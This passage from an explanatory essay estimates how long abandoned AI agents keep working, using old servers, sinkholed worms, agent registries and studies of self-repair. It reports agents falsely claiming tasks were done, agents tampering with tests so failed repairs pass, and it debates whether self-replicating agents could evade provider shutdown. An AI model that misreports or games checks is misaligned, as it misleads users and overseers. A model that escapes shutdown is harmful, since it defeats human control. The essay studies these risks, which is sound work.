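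More ordinary figures come from replies to *Netware 3.12* (modicr, 2013), a Novell forum post sharing the news of the 16-year server. One administrator said that most of their NetWare 6 servers had run for two to three years before being retired. Another said their server had been up for 415 days, and earlier for 697 days before the company moved to new premises. A Slashdot reader recalled that Novell once asked customers for screenshots of their uptimes, and that the winner's was about six years.

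These shorter runs don't give a failure rate either. They ended because people moved or replaced servers that still worked, which nobody does for an abandoned agent. These decisions make machines look less durable than they are, the opposite effect of survivorship bias.

### Worms that outlived their operators

Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, are better evidence than old servers of how long abandoned software keeps running, because researchers can sometimes count a whole population, including the copies that disappear. Each copy contacts an address for instructions, and whoever controls that address can record which computers contact it. Security researchers call an address used this way a sinkhole.

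The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Every day, each copy generated a list of web addresses to check for instructions. A group of companies and researchers registered these addresses before the operators could use them. The operators' last version, released in April 2009, deleted itself on May 3, but earlier versions had no end date and kept running.

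Estimates of Conficker's peak range from 9 to 15 million computers. Six years after the sinkhole began, researchers at Delft University of Technology found nearly a million still infected. An estimate for 2019 was about 500,000. By these figures, the number of infected computers halved every one and a half to two years at first and about every four years later. These rates are rough because the counts used different methods, but a slowdown would be expected if the computers that were easiest to clean or most often replaced dropped out first. The Delft team found no visible effect from national clean-up campaigns. Much of the decline probably came from people replacing or reinstalling their computers.

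PlugX is a family of spying programs that the US Justice Department links to a hacking group working for the Chinese government. One version, from about 2020, spreads through USB sticks and contacts a single IP address. Its operators eventually gave up that address, but the copies kept contacting it. In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it each day, and about 2.5 million contacted it over six months.

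The number of infected computers was probably much smaller than the number of internet addresses, since one computer can use many addresses over time. In the United States, at least 45,000 addresses had contacted the server, but the removal operation cleaned only about 4,258 computers. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. French police and Sekoia began sending it in July 2024, and in August the FBI obtained the first of nine court warrants to send it to computers in the United States. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. The command removed PlugX from the computers but not from USB sticks, so an old stick could infect a computer again.

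In both cases, the worm kept spreading after it lost contact with its operators. Without operators, the copies of PlugX could no longer serve their main purpose, which was spying. Anyone else who had taken over the address before Sekoia did could have controlled them.

The worms' half-lives are in the same range as the earlier estimates of about three years for the self-hosted file sorter and five and a half years for home hardware alone. This is only a loose check, because people remove worms, which shortens their lives, but worms also replace lost copies by infecting more computers. Ordinary agents don't copy themselves, so a group of them with the same failure rate would shrink faster.

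### What the long-lived systems have in common

These systems needed very little from other organisations, and none relied on an outside company to keep offering a model, an API or a web page. The NetWare server needed electricity, and the Amiga needed electricity and the district's own radio link. The worms needed computers with old or badly protected software, which were plentiful.

Their tasks also stayed the same. The signal that started a boiler in 1990 still started it in 2015, and a copy of Windows without Microsoft's fix still had the same flaw. The hourly news agent, by contrast, reads websites whose owners redesign them and sometimes block automated visitors.

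Interruptions rarely mattered either. Both worms started automatically with the computer, so switching it off only paused them. The NetWare server never lost power, which is unusual outside a data center. Staff were there to restart the Amiga, so it hardly needed to be able to restart unaided.

Of the agents considered earlier, the self-hosted file sorter most closely resembles these systems, and it has the longest estimated life. The hourly news agent restarts automatically, but that doesn't help once its model is retired. The old cases therefore support the ranking of the estimates but can't confirm the exact numbers.

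### How long accounts on Moltbook stayed active

Records of AI agents cover much shorter periods. The Moltbook lifespans mentioned earlier, with a median of two and a half minutes, come from *Let There Be Claws*. The paper covers only the site's first 12 days, starting January 28, 2026.

Software rot is far too slow to explain this. The hosted agent in the earlier example, with three tools and a website login, has a hazard of 0.82 a year. At that rate, about 0.7% of such agents would fail within three days. On Moltbook, 86.9% of accounts had lifespans shorter than three days, which would require a hazard about 300 times as high.

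Much of the explanation is in how the researchers measured lifespan. Because they counted from an account's first action to its last, the 6,979 accounts (46.3%) that acted only once had a lifespan of zero. Leaving them out gives a very different picture:

| Active for at least | All accounts | Accounts that acted at least twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40.8% | 76% |
| 24 hours | 23.6% | 44% |
| 72 hours | 13.1% | 24% |

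An account that acted once may have belonged to someone trying out the site, or to an agent that went on to work elsewhere. Many posts were of a kind an account needs to make only once. Of the 2,659 posts in the ten largest topics, 836 were votes, identity checks or commands to create digital tokens, and another 291 were introductions from new accounts.

The short observation period helps explain why the mean lifespan fell from 85 hours for the earliest accounts to 0.7 hours for the latest. The data also contained no replies to comments and at most 100 comments per post, so the researchers could have missed an account's later activity.

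Some accounts may have stopped because of a technical fault. Many Moltbook agents used OpenClaw, whose scheduler was unreliable until an upgrade fixed it two days after the data end. But this was a fault in new software, not the gradual failure of software that had once worked. The public data also can't show whether a person or a program controlled each account.

### Why few registered agents offer a service

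ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, a shared public record that anyone can add to for a fee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 registrations on three networks from the launch in late January to May 13, 2026. It checked whether each agent had a valid description file and whether the file listed at least one service, such as a web address where others could reach the agent.

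| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

The 85% to 97% probably includes entries that never described a working agent, so it isn't the share of agents that failed. A registration creates only a numbered entry, and the owner can leave out the link to the file. Most owners who added the link later did so within a day, so entries still without one probably never described a working agent. On Ethereum, 48% of the entries came from batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid but didn't list a service.

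Only a file that has disappeared or become unreadable could be a sign of rot. On Base, 37% of entries had no link, 25% had a file that didn't follow the standard, and about 27% had a valid file. The other 11% or so had a link that didn't lead to a retrievable file. Xiong and colleagues fetched the files only once, at the end of the period, so even these links may never have worked. They also didn't establish whether the declared services still worked as intended.

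As a rough measure of activity, the researchers looked for changes that owners made more than a day after registration. Owners had made such changes to 3.1% of agents on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain. A lack of changes can show that owners lost interest, but it can't identify abandoned agents that still work, because owners make no changes to abandoned agents whether they work or not.

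A later study found more activity among agents that offered tools to others. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 605 cryptocurrency wallets linked to registered agents that published an MCP service. Between January 1 and August 1, 445 of them (74%) sent at least one successful transaction. The share was 91% on BNB Smart Chain, 85% on Base and 40% on the Celo network.

Like the Moltbook figures, the 74% counts accounts that were ever used, so it doesn't show how long the agents worked or how many were still working in August. A wallet that sent one payment in February and then nothing would count as active. In many cases, the linked wallet may be the owner's own, and the transaction that registered the agent could be enough to make it count.

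### What would measure rot directly

To measure rot, researchers would have to start with a group of agents that all worked on the day their maintenance stopped. They would check each agent's output every week or month, record what failed first, and include the agents that never failed. If an owner switched an agent off, the researchers would count it as working up to that day and unknown afterwards. Otherwise, they would mistake the owner's loss of interest for the agent's failure, as a reader of the Moltbook figures might.

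If the hazard of 0.82 a year is right, 44% of agents like the hosted example should still work after a year, unless their model is retired first. A hazard half as high would leave 66%. A group of 200 independent agents would be large enough to distinguish the two, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

Model providers could get part of the answer from their own logs, much as Sekoia did from its $7 address. Kim's study suggests that many of the scripts failing in the first few months after a retirement will belong to developers who eventually repair them. The number of customer keys still used to request the retired model after one year, and after three, would better show how long abandoned agents keep running once they have stopped working than the early counts would.

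## Whether agents can repair themselves

The estimates so far assume that a part stays broken once it fails. But some agents can read their own error logs and edit their own code, so they might notice that a tool has changed and correct their call without help. Current models can often write such a fix when somebody gives them a clear fault report. They are much worse at noticing a fault that produces no error, and an abandoned agent has nobody to report such faults.

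To repair itself, an agent must notice the failure, find the cause, write a fix, have permission to apply it, and check the result. If these five steps were independent and each succeeded 87% of the time, about half of all repair attempts would succeed (0.87^5 ≈ 0.5).

Many agents have no way to start repairing themselves. In the hourly news agent, for example, the model only chooses pages and writes summaries. The script doesn't give the model error logs or a way to edit files, so a better model wouldn't help the agent repair itself.

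### Noticing a silent change

A 404 error is easy to notice, but it is harder to notice when a service accepts an outdated request and then does the wrong thing. In *Experience Rot* (November 2026), Xu and colleagues tested this with a calendar, a task list and a mail client built for the purpose. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar read a meeting's participants from a field called `attendees`, and the other from `guests`. In the task list, priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Neither version returned an error for a request in the other's format.

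Some agents completed a task on one version and then got a similar task on the same version or the other one. Other agents got only the final task. The six models were Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3, so the results don't cover any Claude, GPT or Gemini model. The table shows how often the final task succeeded. "Incomplete" documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, but not what the value meant.

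| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Outdated experience was therefore worse than none. The agents copied their earlier call instead of checking whether it was still right. When the documentation was complete, agents with experience searched it before making their first change in at most 6% of runs. Many still wrote `attendees` when the tool's own description listed `guests`, and the calendar saved a meeting without participants. The agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, and in 92% of those with incomplete documentation.

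Agents with more outdated experience did worse. After one earlier task, 46% succeeded, but after ten only 26% did. The effect was smaller when the experience was in notes or saved scripts instead of the conversation, but it didn't disappear. An abandoned agent may have made the same call thousands of times, and nobody has tested the effect of that much experience.

Telling the agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. A standing instruction to read the documentation lowered it to 29%, because the agents followed the instruction in the first task and ignored it in the second. Placing the same instruction next to the request raised success to 99%, but didn't help when the documentation lacked the answer. Telling agents in the request to look at what the service had stored resulted in 91% success with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation,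 but took more than twice the usual number of model calls.

These models corrected the fault in 94 of the 97 runs in which they used the old format and then checked the stored result. Qwen3.8-Flash checked every time and nearly always corrected the fault, while three of the other models never checked when the documentation was complete.

The 23% is not a general success rate after an API change, because the services were artificial and every change was silent by design, whereas many real changes cause an error. An agent that starts each run without memory also avoids this problem, although a call written into its code goes out of date in the same way.

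### Memory that gets worse with use

An agent's memory can become less reliable even if its tools stay the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, which feeds agents 50 to 200 sessions of simulated conversations and tests what information they retain. The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of ageing. The examples in the table come from the 50-session runs.

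| Kind of ageing | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Details disappear when the agent rewrites its notes | A running summary lost 88% of facts with GPT-4o mini and 56% with GPT-6 Luna |
| Interference | Similar entries crowd out the right one | Accuracy fell by 37 points in a simple searchable store, with either model |
| Revision | The agent answers with an outdated value | The same store gave an old value for 57% of changed facts with GPT-4o mini and 54% with GPT-6 Luna |
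| Maintenance | An update or a change of model removes stored facts | One self-rewriting memory lost a further 64% of its facts after the researchers replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 |

The last row matters for agents whose provider redirects them to a new model. The damage depended on how the new model rewrote the notes, and a stronger model sometimes lost more. In one case, the agent kept 21 percentage points more of its facts after the change. Memories that stored the original text or separate facts lost almost nothing.

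The six models included three fairly old ones, GPT-4o mini (2024), GPT-5 nano (2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), and three newer ones, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the models managed their own notes, GPT-4o mini lost 76% of facts and GPT-6 Luna lost 9%. But a better model didn't help much when the memory's search function failed to return the right entry. The wrong answers were usually well formed, so an agent could lose its record of an earlier repair without any visible sign. Sessions have no fixed length, so these results can't be converted into months.

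Long repairs also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether nine models could follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. Seven always succeeded on two-step chains, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on 16-step chains. All nine models are old, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama 3 models, and the strongest models now complete far longer tasks. But even a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish only 85% of 16-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks if it can't recover from a mistake.

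Results for old models also matter more here than elsewhere, because an abandoned agent often keeps the model it started with. An agent on GPT-4o mini will have that model's weaknesses until January 2027, however good newer models become.

### Finding the cause

An error often appears far from its cause. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program that used a library function to pick three random coffee shops from a list. A newer version of the library ignored the number three and returned only one shop. The call still ran, but the program ended up with an empty list of shops, and the error messages didn't mention the library.

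Chen and colleagues collected 100 cases like this and gave them to agents running on two low-priced models, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5-Air. In most runs where the agents had no information about the update, they never consulted the library's documentation or code, and in most failed runs they never identified the function that had changed. Reading all the changes would have been impractical, since the old and new versions differed by a median of 115,866 lines.

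The researchers then ran each failing test with both versions of the library, found the first call that returned something different, and gave the agent only the relevant changes. This raised the average pass rate by up to 17% in relative terms. An abandoned agent could make the same comparison only if it still had the old version. It can't do this for most web services, because the old version is unavailable once the provider switches it off.

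### Writing the fix

Agents do much better at writing fixes, but their results vary with how much help the model gets. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real library updates that had required changes to a program's code. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, solved 100 of them (49.3%). The same model solved only 70 in Claude Code, so the software around the model made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved up to 88 and Gemini 3.5 Flash up to 57. Every combination failed on the same 65 tasks.

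*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate with the same model. GPT-5.5 fixed 89.5% of 95 updates, and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 82.1%. These updates involved only ten popular libraries with well-documented changes. The researchers' software also condensed the release notes into short rules and pointed the model to the affected code. In Luo and colleagues' test, the agents had to work this out for themselves, as an abandoned agent would.

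Supplying unedited release notes can even lower the success rate. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it fell by up to 10.5 percentage points for single model calls and 23.2 points for agents. Luo and colleagues had more success when they instructed agents to consult migration guides, update the whole program and test it. This raised the number of solved tasks by 15% for their best combination.

MCP servers are closer to what an agent depends on. In *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026), Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh tested an agent on 60 real faults in these servers. It fixed 34 on the first attempt and 41 within three attempts. A simpler agent using the same model fixed 18 on the first attempt and 26 within three. Many of the remaining failures involved configuration, packaging or changes that had to match across several files.

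| Task | Success rate | Help the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Library updates (Luo and colleagues) | 49% | An instruction to update the library |
| Library updates (Yang and colleagues) | 89% | Condensed release notes and the affected code |
| Faults in MCP servers (Taraghi and colleagues) | 57%, or 68% within three attempts | A written fault report and feedback from tests |

In all three studies, someone had already noticed the problem and asked for a repair, so these rates apply only to the third step, or to the second and third together.

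Replacing a retired model usually needs less code. When Casey and colleagues replaced Claude 3 Haiku, the old prompt worked surprisingly well with other models, and rewriting it automatically brought no clear improvement. The choice of model mattered more. Of 11 candidates, six answered more accurately than the old model, three showed no clear improvement in accuracy, and two couldn't reliably produce the required format. An agent that took the next model on a list could therefore end up with one unsuited to its job.

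AI already helps with many of these changes. Kim found that 43% of the 5,139 commits in the study of model retirements named an AI coding assistant as co-author in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. The trailer doesn't show how much the assistant wrote or who noticed the problem, and about two in five of the commits weren't genuine migrations. People also still maintained these projects, so the 43% is evidence that developers use AI for such work, but not that agents do it unprompted.

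### Why models write outdated code

If a library changes after a model's training data ends, the model still tends to produce the old call, because that is what it saw in training. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `torch.svd()`, a mathematical function in PyTorch that the developers have replaced with `torch.linalg.svd()`. Models that learned from older code keep suggesting the old name. The paper cites an earlier test in which 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated, but that model is now several generations old.

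Models often fail to write working code for a changed library even when given current information. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 library changes too recent for their training data. Given a short description of the change, the models tried to follow it about 75% of the time, and only 43% of those attempts ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%, and asking the models to review their own code improved results by about another 11 points. Most of the models were from 2023 and 2024, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, so current ones probably do better.

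More recent training data only partly solves the problem. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) compared models on three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. Models with training data from after the newest version's release generally did better on that version. But the middle version was difficult partly because a model had to choose between several overlapping ways of writing the same thing.

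Researchers can also change the model itself. Lin and colleagues edited small models to prefer the new calls. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make similar models forget the old calls. This was considerably harder when the library had changed after the training data ended. An abandoned agent on a hosted model can't use either method, because it has no access to the weights.

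A fixed model's knowledge of software falls further out of date every month. This may not matter on a machine that never updates, because the model's knowledge still fits the old libraries. But when a rebuild installs new libraries or an outside service changes, the agent has to make repairs using a model trained on older versions.

### Permission to apply the fix

The researchers in the studies above gave the agents full access to the code, so the results provide little evidence about agents with fewer permissions. An abandoned agent may not be able to write to its own program files or install software. It also can't correct a fault in somebody else's MCP server, even if it could write the fix.

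Some repairs need a decision or a payment from the operator. Earlier examples include Spotify's paid account requirement, login codes sent to the operator's phone and the application for Google's search replacement. A better model can write better code, but it still won't have the operator's phone or the authority to sign a contract. No study has measured how many failures need the operator, but they are probably common among the closures and login checks that contribute most to the earlier estimates.

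### Checking the result

An agent that reports a successful repair may be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a program can check what changed. Among agents that explicitly said when they had finished, 75.8% of failures ended with a false report of success. Across the study's two sets of tasks, the share ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model.

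A second model isn't a reliable check if it only reads the first model's account of its work. Advani found that models acting as judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Agents can also make a failed repair look successful by changing the test. Luo and colleagues found decisive tampering of this kind in 71 of 1,262 failed runs, or about 6%.

Even good tests miss faults. Luo and colleagues write that Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated library update had passed its safety checks and then failed in service, affecting users. The personal assistant that Wu studied had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks, but it still had silent failures that lasted for weeks. People eventually noticed the faults in both cases, but an abandoned agent that wrongly concludes its repair has worked may never look at the problem again.

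### When the only model is gone

An agent needs its model to work out a repair, so if its only model has been retired, it can't work out how to switch to another model. The agent's ordinary code still runs, but it can do only what the programmer wrote in advance. To keep working, the agent must switch models before the retirement date or have a second model that still works.

Model shutdown dates are often available months ahead. OpenAI, for example, includes them in its machine-readable list of models. None of these studies tests whether an unattended agent would look for the date and act on it. Few of the programs in Kim's study had a layer for switching between models.

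The same problem arises with any failure that comes before the model's first reply. If the scheduler stops, a library won't load or the key expires, the agent never reaches its model. The agent also gets no reply if the provider redirects it to a model that doesn't accept the temperature setting it sends. The error message may identify the setting, but the agent has no working model to read it with.

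Self-repair is therefore most useful for failures in tools and web pages, which the agent encounters when its model is already running. In the earlier example of a hosted agent with three tools and a login, the tools and login account for more than 80% of the yearly hazard. But many of those failures are closures or login checks that the agent has no authority to fix.

### A lifespan estimate with half of all failures repaired

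That hosted agent has a hazard of 0.82 a year. If it repairs half of its failures, only the other half end its work, and the hazard falls to 0.41. The table applies the earlier survival formula to several repair rates. It assumes that repairs are immediate and that a repaired part is as reliable as before. The last column assumes OpenAI retires the model after 18 months.

| Share of failures repaired | Yearly hazard | Median life without retirement | Still working when the model is retired |
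|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 10 months | 29% |
| A quarter | 0.61 | 14 months | 40% |
| Half | 0.41 | 20 months | 54% |
| Three-quarters | 0.20 | 41 months | 74% |

If the agent repaired half of its failures and its model stayed available, its median life would be 20 months. The model is retired before then, so the actual median is 18 months. With self-repair, the retirement date becomes the main limit on the agent's life instead of a minor one, and the ability to change models matters much more.

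If half of the agents that reach the retirement date switched successfully, 27% of the original group would continue on a new model. About 15% would still be working three years after set-up, if the new model lasts that long. Without repairs, none would work beyond 18 months.

Half is probably too optimistic for an unattended agent today. The best agents in Luo and colleagues' test solved about half of the tasks after being told exactly which library to update. That share has probably risen since, because GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model. But an abandoned agent would also have to notice the problem and have permission to fix it, so a quarter seems a more reasonable guess for an agent that can edit its own code. For a simple script like the hourly news agent, the first row applies.

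Repair makes less difference to a self-hosted agent that sorts files, because software can't replace a broken disk. If the agent repaired half of its software and storage failures but none of its hardware failures, its median life would rise from 38 months to about 51.

### Whether providers could still stop an agent

If an agent can repair itself, it matters whether anyone could stop it from outside. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the risk of agents that spread like computer viruses. An OpenClaw-type agent consists of a few text files, which an open-source program runs using a language model. Copying those files is much easier than stealing a model's weights, but the copies depend more on outside resources. Ordinary abandoned agents don't copy themselves, but they also depend on outside resources.

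One side of the debate sees this dependence as a safeguard, because if only a few companies offer models good enough for long, complicated tasks, those companies can cut off a dangerous agent. This argument was more convincing at the start of 2026, when open-weight models, which anyone can download, were weaker at such tasks. The best of them are now only some months behind the leading hosted models. Luo and colleagues didn't test any open-weight models, so it is unclear how well these models repair software.

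The safeguard also requires a provider to recognise the agent. An abandoned agent that summarises news looks like any other paying customer, so its provider has no obvious reason to block it. Retiring a model stops every agent that requests it and has no working substitute, whether or not the provider recognises the agent. However, retirement happens on the provider's schedule and affects everyone else who uses the model.

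The other side replies that open weights and a varied population of agents would make a coordinated shutdown very hard. An agent that could move between providers, or fall back on a model on its own machine, would keep working if it lost access to any one company. Open weights weaken a single provider's control because any hosting company can offer the same model. But the largest open models need far more powerful hardware than most people have at home, so an agent that uses one usually still depends on a hosting company. An agent that falls back on a small local model may lose much of its ability to repair itself.

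There is less evidence for the varied population, since most of the projects in Kim's study stayed with one provider. The reply also relies on evolution, in which agents copy themselves with small changes and the more durable versions spread. These changes can just as easily make a copy worse, and many lineages would die out. Abandoned agents that don't copy themselves can't evolve at all.

A further argument is that old models will lose out even while they still run, because an agent that has to earn money for its hosting competes with organisations that have newer models and more computing power. A model as good as GPT-3 might have made its owner rich in 2011, but a business built on it today would quickly lose its customers to better competitors.

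The pace of new releases supports this for agents that pay their own costs, especially those with a fixed model. The main objection is that models are also becoming cheaper to run, so a modest agent may need very little income. No good evidence shows which effect is stronger. The cryptocurrency records described earlier show that some agents' wallets make payments, but not whether any agent earns enough to cover its costs.

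Most abandoned agents don't need to compete for income, because a forgotten card or company account pays their bills. Competition for hosting still affects them. Anthropic retires old models partly to free capacity for new ones, so an agent can lose its model even though its bill is paid. A self-hosted agent on somebody's home computer avoids both kinds of competition. It can keep using an outdated model for as long as the machine works and the household pays for electricity.
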